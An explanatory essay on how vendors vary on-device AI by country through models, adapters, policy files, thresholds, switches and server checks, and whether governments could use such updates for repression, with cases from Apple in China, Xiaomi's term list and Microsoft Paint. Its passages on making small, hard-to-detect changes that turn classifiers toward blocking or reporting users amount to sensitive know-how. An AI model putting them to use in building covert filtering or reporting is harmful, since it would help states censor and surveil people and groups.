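# Region-Specific AI Updates on Personal Devices as a Tool of State Repression

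## How AI on personal devices is updated, and why that worries people

A region-specific AI update is a change that a vendor makes remotely to the AI software on phones or computers in one country but not in others. The vendor is whichever company controls a device's operating system or its updates, such as Apple, Google or Xiaomi. Many of these changes are routine. They might, for instance, add support for another language or set a different age limit. The concern is that a government could use such updates to make the AI on people's own devices work against them, for example by blocking a banned text, reporting who wrote it or identifying members of a minority.

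### Models that run on the device

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own phone or computer rather than on a company's server. In 2026 Apple described two for its own products. One has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the other has 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. On Android, according to Google's *About Android AICore*, a system service runs a model called Gemini Nano, which summarises recordings, corrects writing, suggests replies in messaging apps and flags messages that look like scams. These features work in airplane mode, and Google says the data they process never leaves the phone. This is more private than sending everything to a server, but it also means that software able to interpret messages and recordings now runs on the device itself, where it can access them in unencrypted form.

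A classifier is a narrower kind of model that scores how well an input fits a category, such as "nudity". Communication Safety, an Apple feature for children's iPhones, uses a classifier on the phone to check incoming photos. If a photo appears to contain nudity, the phone blurs it and shows a warning. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 needs the parent to enter it before viewing the photo. Apple doesn't receive the photo or learn that the classifier flagged it unless the child chooses to report the sender.

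The phone decides what to do with an image by comparing the classifier's score to a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1, that the classifier gives a nude photo 0.97 and a beach photo 0.62. With a threshold of 0.9, the phone blurs only the nude photo, but at 0.6 it blurs both. Lowering the threshold catches more of what the classifier is meant to detect, but also more innocent pictures. Google warns users that the equivalent feature in its Messages app may flag images without nudity and miss images that contain it.

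Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses the mix of false positives and missed detections, and can change it without retraining the model. The threshold may be stored in a policy file, a list of rules, terms or thresholds kept separate from the model. The response to a positive result is also a choice. Apple's software blurs the picture, but software could just as easily use the same score to block the picture or notify someone else.

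The type of content a feature detects can also change. Apple's Communication Safety detected only nudity until iOS 27 added gore and violence. Some settings already depend on the user's age and location. Apple turns the feature on by default for children under 18 and notes that its age requirements vary by state, country or region. Google leaves its version off by default for adults.

### How an update reaches a device

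An update channel is any route by which a vendor changes a device remotely, including system updates, firmware, app updates, model downloads and settings files. For a system update, the vendor builds a new version of the software and signs it by computing a short digest of the files and using a secret key to produce a signature over the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The device recomputes the digest from the files it has received and installs the software only if the digest matches the signature, so changing even one character in the files makes the check fail.

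Apple's *Secure software updates* describes an additional step. Before installing an update, the device sends Apple's server a digest of each component, a random number to prevent reuse of an old approval, and its chip's unique identification number. The server checks the digests against the versions Apple currently permits, adds the chip number and signs the result. Each time the device starts, it verifies that the signature comes from Apple and matches both the software and that particular chip. This prevents an attacker from copying an old, vulnerable version from one phone to another, but it also means that Apple approves every installation separately for each device. Apple doesn't describe approving a special version for a single phone, but the cryptography would work equally well for that.

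Devices often install AI models with less notice to the user than they give for a system update. AICore, an Android service, downloads new versions of Gemini Nano in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days in case the new one fails. AICore, rather than the apps that use the model, handles updates and safety features, according to Google's developer page *Gemini Nano*. On desktop computers, Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports a complaint by the computer scientist Alexander Hanff that the browser downloads Gemini Nano without prompting the user. The reporter found the file, which was more than 4 gigabytes, in a normally hidden folder on a Mac.

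The Android component that classifies nude images had a similar reception. In February 2025, users began to complain that an app called SafetyCore had appeared on their phones. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* reported over a billion installations and noted that the app had no settings screen. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* states that the component runs only when an app requests a classification, and that Google does not receive the results. Both episodes show how quickly a vendor can put AI software on a great many devices and how little most owners would notice, though neither is evidence of abuse.

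A valid signature proves who issued the software and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the software does or whether other people received the same file. The signature on a file of model parameters is equally valid whether the model was trained to recognise nudity or the banners of an opposition party. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls signatures "a certificate of origin" and lists ways correctly signed software could reach users without the company meaning to release it, including stolen keys and malicious insiders. Police have exploited trust in updates at least once. French and Dutch officers took over the update server of EncroChat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, and used it to send out a doctored version that made the traffic easy to intercept. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) cites the case as a failure of a trusted insider,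 not of the software.

### Client-side scanning and perceptual hashing

Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's device for material that someone else has defined as unwanted. It came to prominence as a way around end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message, because the device can check the content before encrypting it or after decrypting it. In the usual design, described by Abelson and colleagues, an outside body compiles a list of forbidden material and the vendor delivers it to devices in an ordinary update. The device looks for matches, a server and perhaps a human reviewer check them again, and confirmed matches may go to the police. Later updates revise the list. Landau (2021), in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a shorter article on the same research, presents supporters' argument that because the scan is local, nothing leaks from the phone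 of a person who has none of the listed material. Landau and the other critics reply that the scan can reach notes and photos that would otherwise never have left the device, and that it searches whole populations without a warrant or individual suspicion.

The usual way to look for known images is perceptual hashing, which gives each image a short fingerprint. Unlike the digests used in code signing, which change completely with the smallest alteration, this fingerprint stays nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the image. The device can thus compare photos with a list of fingerprints without holding the forbidden pictures themselves. It also needs a threshold for how closely two fingerprints must match. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) tested thresholds from 0 to 96 on a million images. Changes in brightness and contrast did little to defeat any of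 the methods, but other edits affected some methods more than others, and a newer hash withstood edits better than Apple's NeuralHash.

Apple built NeuralHash for a plan, announced in August 2021, to have iPhones compare photos bound for the company's cloud storage with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* explains that the company could interpret the matching material only once the number of matches passed a threshold. Its staff would then review the material and report it to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. Apple had postponed the plan by October that year.

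A hash list finds near copies of pictures that somebody has already collected, so it could track one protest poster as it spread. A classifier finds new examples of a type, so it could pick out previously unseen photographs of protests. Text can also be scanned with a simple word list. Abelson and colleagues mention a list of some 5,000 words that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to look for drugs and guns. They expect that, on ordinary phones, a threshold based on such a list would flag many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

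Whether blurring nude images counts as client-side scanning is disputed. In The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025), Google denies that SafetyCore does client-side scanning, on the grounds that users control it and that it classifies only what an app submits. Abelson and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include systems that only show the user a warning or alert a parent. Who chose the category a system detects and who learns the result matter more than the label. Apple chose the category for Communication Safety, and the child holding the phone ordinarily learns the result, but an update could change either of these.

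### The argument for concern

The oldest objection to scanning on devices is function creep, in which a system built for one purpose is extended to others. The objection returned in 2026 with a British plan to legally require Apple and Google to block nude images for children, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*. The encrypted messaging service Signal predicted that systems of this kind "will be expanded" to censor and surveil, in Britain and abroad, according to Brussels Signal's *Signal accuses UK of creating a mass surveillance system* (2026).

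A prediction like Signal's bundles several claims together. Applied to regional AI updates, it rests on five premises:

1. A vendor can use updates to make one AI system behave differently in different countries.
2. Such a system can be aimed at people and not only at content.
3. Some governments would want this, despite the tools they already have.
4. Those governments could make vendors comply.
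5. Technical and legal checks would not reliably prevent the change or expose it.

If all five hold, a government could use a compelled update (a change it orders the vendor to make) to turn the devices its citizens carry into tools of repression, and the owners might never find out.

Companies already routinely vary their AI between countries, through the model, the policy file or the settings. Apple (2025) listed "adhering to local laws and regulations" as part of adapting the safety of its models to new regions. It also trained its guardrail models, which intercept harmful prompts, on language-specific data. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, relays reports that Apple trained a separate model for China with the Chinese company Alibaba.

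To single someone out, a vendor would have to add a capability such as face recognition or send a targeted update to chosen devices, because a nudity classifier is not built to identify the person in a picture. Abelson and colleagues predicted that vendors would probably face pressure to add face recognition for a benign purpose, since the American clearing house that handles abuse images also searches for missing children.

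The same researchers point out that governments outside the richer democracies tend to face weaker legal limits and object to a wider range of content, typically including content related to LGBTQ people, activists and political rivals. But a state that can already tap networks, seize phones and buy spyware may not need a phone maker's help. The worry therefore depends on what AI on every device would add, such as the ability to read everyone's messages before they are encrypted, at little cost per person.

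Governments' legal power to compel a vendor varies by jurisdiction. Abelson and colleagues argued in 2021 that the European Union, Australia and Britain all had laws that would let them order companies to retarget existing scanning systems. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the British regulator Ofcom declined in November 2026 to require scanning on phones, saying that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". Ofcom was referring only to the Online Safety Act, so the two positions can both be right, but its decision shows that a government that wants scanning does not necessarily have the legal power to order it.

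The most developed technical check is the transparency log, a public, append-only record of released versions that anyone can compare with what is installed on a device. Google keeps such a log for its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026, so that a "one-off" version for a single target would be detectable. *Binaries Under Doormats*, by a member of the Google team writing as davek, lists secret legal orders among the threats and argues that full logging makes covert distribution infeasible. However, a log entry shows only that a version exists, not what it does, and a regional version that the vendor had logged would pass the check. Where a government censors openly, exposure may change little, and only a check that prevents the update would help.

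The argument needs all five premises to be true, so the probability that it holds can be no higher than that of its least likely premise. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. In practice the premises are linked, since a government that badly wants this capability is also more likely to pass a law compelling vendors to supply it. Links like this can raise the combined probability.

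## How one AI system can behave differently in each country

The first of the five premises rests more on documented practice than on prediction. Methods of varying an AI system's behavior by country range in size from a separate model for one country, which may run to gigabytes, to a single number in a settings file or a rule on the vendor's server. Small changes matter most to the argument for concern because they take little effort and the device's owner is unlikely to notice them.

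### Separate models

The most visible method is to give a country its own model. A prominent example is Apple's service for mainland China, which combines Apple's own model with others from Alibaba and Baidu, according to Park in *Apple Trained a Proprietary China LLM With Alibaba's Help*. A less political example is the iPhone filter that separates promotional text messages from transactional ones, such as order updates. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 AI model files from Apple devices and firmware images (the packages used to install a device's operating system) and found separate message filters for Brazilian Portuguese, Indian English and American English.

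The Brazilian and Indian filters use the same nine-layer network design, which takes raw text. The American filter is a 21-layer network of a different type, and other software has to turn the text into numbers first. A user's locale (their language and region) therefore determines what kind of model sorts their messages and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

Some of these differences look accidental. In a test of 20 messages, the Indian filter sorted all of them correctly, while the main Brazilian filter sorted only 55 percent correctly. The researchers compared the two models' descriptions field by field and found only one difference, in the component that converts words to numbers. Twenty messages are too few to measure accuracy well, but a gap like this is more likely a defect than a policy, so uneven behaviour between countries is weak evidence of intent.

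The Indian filter takes up about 1.5 megabytes, but general-purpose models are much larger. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) found that a Mac with Apple's AI features enabled loaded 23 additional disk images, and that the images it mounted in that step totaled 7.2 gigabytes. Anyone who monitored downloads or compared files could notice a replacement that large in one country.

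A vendor can also send the same files to different countries. The iOS 26.0 firmware image that Agyemang and colleagues examined contained both the Indian and the American filters, and the locale determines which model runs. Two owners could therefore have identical files on their phones and still get different behaviour.

Finding a model is also easier than understanding it. Its parameters are a long series of unlabelled numbers. Agyemang and colleagues had to write their own conversion tools before they could run 155 of Apple's compiled models on an ordinary computer. Once a model runs, researchers can test it, but they will find a hidden behaviour only if they happen to try an input that triggers it.

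### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes what a model does without altering the model itself. Apple (2025) runs its AI features by using different adapters on top of one shared on-device model.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a large grid of numbers, the matrix W. The kind of adapter Apple uses, called low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. Instead of Wx, the layer computes:

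Wx + BAx

Suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. Apple's toolkit for app developers trains adapters of rank 32, which means B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Together, B and A would hold about 131,000 numbers, about 3 percent as many as W. A vendor could use a file of that relative size to change how a model summarises news or answers questions in one country, while keeping the same base model in every country.

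Apple describes adapters for particular features and a multilingual adapter for its guardrail models, but not adapters for particular countries. Each developer's adapter works with only one version of the base model, and Apple's software already downloads only the adapter that matches the version on the device. Selecting adapters by country as well would be a small technical change. Someone who discovered an extra adapter on phones in a single country would know that something differed there, but would have to run the model with and without the adapter to learn what it changed.

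### Policy files

A policy file can be smaller than an adapter and much easier to read. Apple keeps an "overrides list" of terms that need special handling. A slur in a prompt, for example, may trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from generating a custom emoji. When Apple discovers a new risk, it may add terms to the list while it works on a fix for a later version of the model.

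In 2025, somebody published decrypted copies of the safety files from Apple's AI features. There is little evidence that these files vary by country. In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, a user called tibpoe reported that the American filter list for suggested email replies banned phrases such as "black americans" and "illegal immigrant", and that the Danish list banned the same phrases in Danish. The user had expected the Danish list to include "migrant" or "gypsy". This is one user's account, and the user found the files hard to follow. If it is accurate, Apple had built its filters so that each locale could have its own list, but had made the Danish list by translating the American one.

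Apple has used different lists of political keywords in different regions to filter the messages that customers of its online store wanted engraved on their products. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested this filter in six regions. Its *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) found that mainland China had the most filtered keywords, at 1,045, followed by Hong Kong and Taiwan. Six months later, Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) found that Apple had removed its Chinese political censorship in Taiwan but still filtered political keywords in Hong Kong. The filter matched keywords in a web store, so it involved neither AI nor software on a personal device, but it shows that a vendor can maintain political lists by region and change one without changing the others.

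With a language model, the policy can be a written instruction. Willison (2024) reproduced text from Apple's files that appeared to belong to a safety filter for image requests. The text was an instruction to label each request safe or unsafe and to name the categories it violated, from a list that included drugs, nudity, weapons and "Terrorism or extremism". Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* gives the location of such files on a Mac but leaves open whether they directly shaped the results users saw. The files were in a store called AssetsV2, whose contents Apple's devices download on demand, separately from the operating system.

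A system is easier to redirect when its categories are written out as text. A classifier trained only on nudity can't pick out protest banners, whatever its settings, because it never learned what they look like. With a general-purpose model, a vendor could try adding the two words "protest banners" to the file that lists unsafe categories, though how well this worked would depend on what the model had learned in training.

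Anyone who opened the file would also see those two words and understand their purpose, though such a small change is easy to overlook. A regional model is easier to notice, but its purpose is harder to work out. Encryption makes a policy file harder to inspect. Outsiders could find Apple's safety files on a device, but could not read them until somebody decrypted them.

### Thresholds

Apple's American message filter stores its threshold for promotional messages in a separate settings file. Agyemang and colleagues found that the threshold was 0.85, and the filter treats any message with a lower score as transactional. The file also had empty lists for text patterns, which Apple could use to add rules about particular phrases.

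A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the policy file. Someone in each of three countries receives the same image, and the same classifier gives it a score of 0.72. Each country's policy file contains only a threshold and an action to take when a score reaches it.

| Country | Threshold | Action at or above the threshold | Result for the image scored 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Block | Ignored |
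| B | 0.7 | Block | Blocked |
| C | 0.6 | Report | Reported |

Countries A and B differ only in the threshold. Country C also changes the action, which matters more than its lower threshold, since phones there would report an image scoring 0.72 even at B's threshold of 0.7. The lower threshold adds images that phones in A and B would ignore, such as one scoring 0.65. If one harmless photo in 1,000 scores 0.6 or higher and people in C take 10 million harmless photos a day, their phones would send 10,000 mistaken reports daily.

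If the file stores the threshold in four bytes and the action in one, at most five bytes differ between any two of these countries. For a classifier the size of the Indian message filter, that is about one byte for every 300,000 in the model. The classifiers themselves are identical, so comparing them alone would reveal no difference.

The example assumes that phones in all three countries already contain code to block an image and code to report it. If the vendor had never written the reporting code, country C would need a much larger update, and researchers who examined that update could find the new code. Dormant code is therefore an important warning sign, because it lets a vendor start reporting images by changing settings, without first spending time building the feature.

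### Switches and how a device determines its country

A switch turns a feature on or off with a single yes-or-no value. Apple has used one for political content. It hid the Taiwanese flag emoji on iPhones set to the mainland China region and later extended this to Hong Kong and Macau, as Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) recounts. Owners could see the effect by looking for the flag on the emoji keyboard, but they would see no such sign of a switch that started a background check on their photos.

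The emoji rule depended on a setting that the owner could change, but Apple's newer system uses more kinds of information. hsu.cy's *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* (2024) describes two iPhone software components that control regional features. MobileGestalt stores facts about the device, including the suffix of its model number (such as LL/A on an American phone) and a region code (such as CH for a phone made for the mainland Chinese market). Eligibility combines some of these facts with the phone's language settings, the billing country of the owner's account and the country where the phone appears to be.

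The iPhone uses more than satellite positioning to estimate that last item. A background program called countryd combines the phone's location, the country code from mobile networks and SIM cards, country information from nearby Wi-Fi access points, and the country estimates of other devices in the area. Swapping the SIM card or turning off location services would therefore remove only part of the evidence.

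Apple first built its Eligibility system to comply with a 2021 South Korean law on app payments, then expanded it for the European Union's Digital Markets Act. Many of its rules give people in those places more choice, such as access to other app stores. But the same system also disables podcast transcripts in Belarus, Russia and China, and on phones made for the Chinese market it adds "(China)" after the names of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

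Some of these rules are in the phone's program code. Others are in a configuration file in AssetsV2, the store that devices can update without a new operating system. One entry in that file allows apps to use outside payment systems if the owner's account has a billing country on a list of mostly EU members and the phone is in one of the listed countries. A separate rule allows this on iPhones and iPads if the account's billing country is South Korea.

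If an Austrian moves to Brazil for a few months and keeps an Austrian account, their iPhone no longer meets the location condition, but the file specifies a grace period of 2,592,000 seconds, or 30 days, before the phone disables the feature. The file sets no location condition for South Korean accounts, so a traveller with one would keep the feature for the whole trip.

Restrictions tied to a phone's hardware apply wherever the phone goes. In September 2024, an iPhone with the region code CH could not use Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative AI features, even outside China. hsu.cy drew this condition and two others, both about language rather than location, from an open-source reconstruction of the software. Going by these three conditions alone, an American phone would have kept the features on a visit to Beijing. But according to the same analysis, Apple was also withholding them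 from users in the European Union, which none of the three conditions explains, so the reconstruction probably missed some rules.

Whoever writes a rule's conditions also chooses whom it affects. A rule based on location alone covers everyone in the country, including tourists and foreign correspondents. If the rule also requires a local billing country, it excludes most visitors, and a researcher who brings a foreign phone to test the feature may find nothing unusual. A rule based on the phone's region code would still apply to emigrants abroad until they bought another phone.

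Owners have sometimes bypassed such rules. People who wanted Apple Intelligence on Chinese or European iPhones used a flaw in the backup system to replace the region code and change the stored record of which features the phone could use. Apple fixed the flaw in a test version of iOS 18.1, shortly before it released the features to the public.

### The term list in Xiaomi phones

In 2021, Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre found dormant filtering code, a list of political terms and a regional switch together in one phone, the Xiaomi Mi 10T 5G (*Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania*, 2021). Five of Xiaomi's own apps, including the web browser and the program that installs other apps, regularly downloaded a file called MiAdBlacklistConfig from a server in Singapore. The file had 449 entries, including the names of religious and political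 groups and social movements. The apps also contained code that could block incoming content containing these terms.

Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence, which oversees the centre, said the terms were in Chinese characters and included phrases meaning "free Tibet" and "democratic movement". The filter was off in phones supplied to Lithuania, but they still received new versions of the list. According to the ministry, Xiaomi could turn the filter on remotely at any time without the owner's permission. The ministry also considered it possible to add terms in the Latin alphabet.

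Xiaomi replied that it had never restricted its users in this way and never would, according to Commsrisk, a news site about telecommunications risks. Android Authority pointed out that, in its statement, Xiaomi did not deny that the phones could censor or that it sent lists of blocked keywords to its apps.

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, then examined Xiaomi phones for several months. In January 2022, Rinke and Knolle reported for Reuters that it had found no evidence of censorship functions and nothing that required further investigation. XDA Developers' *Germany's security watchdog finds no evidence of censorship on Xiaomi phones* offers an explanation for the disagreement. Its author had independently examined the list and found signs that it belonged to an ad filter. The "Ad" in the file's name fits this explanation, and a company that sells advertising space in China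 has an obvious reason to keep "free Tibet" out of the ads.

The German statement doesn't explain what the BSI thought the list was for, so the filter's purpose remains in dispute. Neither agency reported that Xiaomi had ever turned the filter on in Europe. Even if it applied only to advertisements, Xiaomi had sent European phones a list of Chinese political terms and code that could use it to filter content, and kept updating the list while the filter was off. The filter matched keywords without AI. An AI model could also catch paraphrases and images that contained none of the 449 terms.

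### Checks with a remote server

A vendor can also vary what an on-device model does without changing anything on the device, if the software has to consult a server before the model runs. Microsoft's Paint works this way on Windows computers with a dedicated AI chip. In August 2026 the software engineer Xusheng Li traced how the program generates an image, and *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, an analysis that followed soon after, sets out the sequence:

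1. Paint sends the user's prompt and settings to Microsoft's moderation servers.
2. If the prompt passes, the server returns a modified version of it, along with two single-use identification numbers.
3. The computer's own chip runs the model and produces the image.
4. Paint hides one of the numbers in the image's pixels as an invisible watermark. If this fails, the user gets no image.
5. When the user saves the image, Paint uploads it to Microsoft to obtain a signed label stating where it came from.

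Li examined the program's components and reproduced its requests to the moderation service, according to CyberInsider. Microsoft tells users that the feature requires an account and an internet connection, and that a cloud service filters content. Its documentation for the local features doesn't mention the invisible watermark or how long the company keeps the records.

The published accounts describe no differences between countries, but Microsoft could easily introduce them during the exchange in the first two steps. A server can usually infer a user's country from the account or the internet address. It could then refuse a prompt about a banned politician in one country, or quietly rewrite it, while every computer in the world held the same version of Paint. Comparing the files on two computers would not reveal the difference, so outsiders would have to send the same prompts from several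 countries and compare the results. The server also receives each prompt along with the user's identity, so a vendor could start reporting users to the police without adding any code to their computers.

*Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* gives four reasons for vendors to keep their rules on servers. Vendors can respond to new kinds of misuse without waiting for a software release. They can keep central records to trace abuse. A signed label is credible only if users can't access the signing key. The law generally holds the provider responsible for an AI service, even when the model runs on a customer's computer.

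Apple puts some governance on the device, including its overrides list and message-filter threshold, so the analysis overstates its case in the heading that says nobody does this. The analysis also found no sign that Apple's photo editing consults a server for each request. Rules stored on the phone continue to apply in airplane mode, but researchers can extract and study them. Rules on a server stop working when the owner disconnects, although in Paint the image generator stops too.

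## When obeying local law becomes repression

A definition of repression that rests on legality alone can't distinguish between two updates that local law requires. Letting South Koreans pay for apps outside a vendor's own store isn't repression, but dropping a banned politician's name from news summaries may be, even if both changes arrive through the same update channel.

State repression is a government's use of censorship, surveillance or force to stop people from exercising basic rights, such as criticising officials, practising a religion or organising, or to punish them for doing so. An update that a vendor makes to comply with local law can still be repression, because the term describes what the update does to people, whatever the vendor's reason for making it. The definition covers a vendor that censors in advance because it expects an order, since the government still gets what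 it wants. It excludes a company that removes a feature to save money, because no government is using that change against anybody.

Four questions help to place a particular change:

1. What does the system do: withhold an answer, block an act or report a person?
2. What does it target: content, an individual or a group?
3. Does the law behind it meet human rights standards?
4. Do users know about it?

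When an assistant withholds an answer, the user can still look elsewhere. A phone that blocks a picture from being sent closes off one way of communicating, and a phone that reports its owner can lead to an arrest that no later update will undo. Mistakes also become more serious in that order, from a moment's irritation to a police interview. But withholding isn't always mild if most people in a country ask the same few assistants and the government also censors websites, because an answer missing from one assistant may be missing from all of them.

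Unlike a targeted update, which can reach a single person, a content filter affects everyone who handles the content. But a filter can still single out a group without naming it, so the people it affects matter more than the category written in the policy file. A list of banned Tibetan religious phrases, for example, mostly affects Tibetans because they are most of the people who type those phrases.

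The most important question is whether the local law meets human rights standards. These broadly allow a state to limit speech or privacy only through a clear law, for a legitimate purpose and no further than that purpose requires. A law against sharing images of child abuse can meet this test, but a law against mocking the president can't. If the law meets the test and the system stays within that law, the vendor is engaged in ordinary compliance, even if the system reports someone. If the law fails the test, the vendor is helping with repression, and how serious that is depends on what the system does and to whom.

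Disclosing a restriction doesn't justify a bad law, but it changes what people can do about it. People who are told that a topic is unavailable in their country know to look elsewhere, but they have no reason to if they are shown a summary with no sign that it was edited. Secrecy alone doesn't prove repression, because police with a proper warrant don't warn the suspect.

### Missing features in Europe

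The easy cases involve privacy and competition laws. Apple initially withheld its AI features from both the European Union and China because of local legislation, according to 9to5Mac. The iOS 18.4 update brought them to the EU but not to China. In November 2026, Apple's rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, was missing from both regions, according to Hüber's *Qwen-Chatbot* (2026).

That month, the same feature was missing from phones in Paris and Beijing. In Europe's case, the answers to all four questions are reassuring. Apple withheld a product and targeted no opinion, person or group. European competition and privacy law mainly restrains companies on behalf of their users, and owners could see that the assistant was missing. Europeans may resent the law, or suspect Apple of blaming it for a business decision, but they haven't been repressed.

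In China, a company needs the government's approval before it can offer generative AI to the public, and approval depends partly on which questions the AI refuses to answer. A researcher who finds a difference between two countries' phones therefore has to look beyond the files on the phones to find out which law produced it.

### Apple's AI in China

In November 2024, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told the Financial Times that foreign device makers could expect simple approval if they used Chinese models that had already been cleared. Companies that used their own models faced a "difficult and long process", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024).

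In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI in its phones in China. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* summarises a Bloomberg story from the same month, which reported that Alibaba was building on-device software that could analyse and modify Apple's models. This software layer would filter content at the government's direction without the user's knowledge. Apple was then aiming to launch Apple Intelligence in China as early as May 2025.

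It missed that date by more than a year, although the features briefly appeared on Chinese devices without approval in March 2026. Apple told China Daily, a state-run newspaper, that a bug had momentarily given access to AI models normally available only in other regions. eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn't Supposed to)* quotes the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, who wrote that the service had been "ready to go for months" and that Apple had pulled it offline. A Shanghai lawyer, You Yunting, thought that even this short release could have broken rules on security evaluations, algorithm filings and data protection. If Apple's explanation is right, one software error gave people in China access to models that their government had not approved. A similar error could impose a country's restrictions on people outside it.

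On 15 July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration published a list of seven approved phone AI services. It was the regulator's first clearance of models tailored for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The list covered Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia, so an iPhone owner who dislikes the rules can't avoid them by switching to another of these brands.

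Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's help. The story, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, relied on three unnamed people, and neither company responded to requests for comment. Reuters said this would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own AI model in China, but could not establish how the model would work alongside the Chinese ones.

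A second regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, gave Apple permits to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, to its phones, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple announced the launch on 31 October and opened testing to developers on 4 November. By 8 December it had sent out a release candidate, the version that becomes final if testers find no serious fault. The Chinese portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布* (2026), expected the public release the following week.

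The first features include writing tools, notification summaries, live translation and object removal for photos. *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they run on Apple's own models. Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026) describes Apple as relying on Qwen to comply with Beijing's rules, but that can explain only part of Apple's compliance, because Qwen answers only the requests that users pass to it. Something else, whether special training, a filter or both, must make Apple's own summaries and rewrites acceptable to the regulator.

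### A different chatbot behind the same button

Outside China, Siri can pass a hard question to OpenAI's ChatGPT. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are not available in China, so Chinese iPhones use Qwen instead. A chatbot maker that doesn't want to build a censored version for a country can stay out of that country, and the phone's vendor can use a local chatbot that already meets the local rules. OpenAI then has nothing to censor, but someone who asks Siri the same question in Shanghai and in San Francisco gets answers from different companies, each subject to a different government.

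Apple tells users about this substitution. The phone asks for permission before it sends a question, document or image to Qwen, and owners can leave the integration off, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). Alibaba has promised not to train its models on these requests. An owner who picks "Ask Qwen" knows whose chatbot is answering but may not know what it has left out.

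The filter reported for Apple's own features is less visible. In August 2026 a developer found text in a test version of iOS 27 that described a "security mechanism" from an unnamed local company. The phone would download the mechanism and update it automatically, according to TechNode. Bloomberg's earlier account makes Alibaba the obvious candidate, but this is an inference.

MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) adds that phones sold in mainland China download this content-filtering mechanism and keep the Chinese version when their owners travel. The site gives no source, but the claim is consistent with Apple's earlier restriction on phones with the region code CH. If the claim is right, the filter would apply even in countries whose laws don't require it.

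The filter would not affect most foreign visitors to China if Apple keeps its earlier rules. Before the launch, a phone bought abroad lost the features only if it was in mainland China and its owner's account was also registered there, according to Apple's *How to get the next generation of Apple Intelligence*.

### China's test for generative AI

All AI models operating in China must pass a test meant to stop them from giving citizens information on banned topics, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 9to5Mac. The test covers Qwen3, a version of Alibaba's model adapted for Apple devices. The Human Rights Foundation notes that providers must also uphold the Communist Party's "core socialist values" and suppress prohibited content.

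The most specific figures come from a weak source, a summary on a market-news site. AllMind AI's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* describes a test of 2,000 prompts in which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of those that could lead to politically sensitive content. The question sets change every month. The headline implies that the model should refuse all 2,000 questions, but the text could also describe a test that mixes sensitive questions with ordinary ones.

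If the headline is right, a model needs 1,900 refusals to pass and may answer the other 100 forbidden questions. A model that refuses each question with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, would pass only about half the time. Raising that probability to 96 percent would raise its chance of passing to about 99 percent. A vendor therefore needs only a small extra margin as long as the test questions resemble the ones it prepared for. New questions every month make that resemblance less certain, which gives the vendor a reason to have its model refuse whole subjects and not only particular claims.

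A refusal rate also doesn't measure needless refusals, so a model that declined every request would score 100 percent. To keep an assistant useful, a regulator would have to limit how many harmless questions the assistant may refuse, and anyone judging the harm of the test would need to know that limit.

Chatbot users can notice a refusal because they ask a question and get no answer. Apple's features mostly work on text that already exists, so omissions are harder to notice. If a filter removes a message about a strike from a notification summary of five messages, the device's owner sees a summary of the other four and may never open the fifth. A test based on questions and refusals would also miss this omission.

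After the test, Apple must also let the government approve continuing updates to the AI models, according to ChinaTechNews.com. A company can change a separate filter faster than it can retrain a model, which may be why the phone has one. None of the published descriptions makes clear whether each new version of the filter also needs approval or the local company can change it at will.

### What leaves the phone

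The text in the iOS 27 test version bears directly on whether Chinese iPhones report their owners. According to TechNode, it describes requests that the phone processes itself, without sending them to Apple or the company that supplies the security mechanism. It also describes Apple collecting some information anonymously and sharing it as totals for many people. TechNode doesn't name the recipient.

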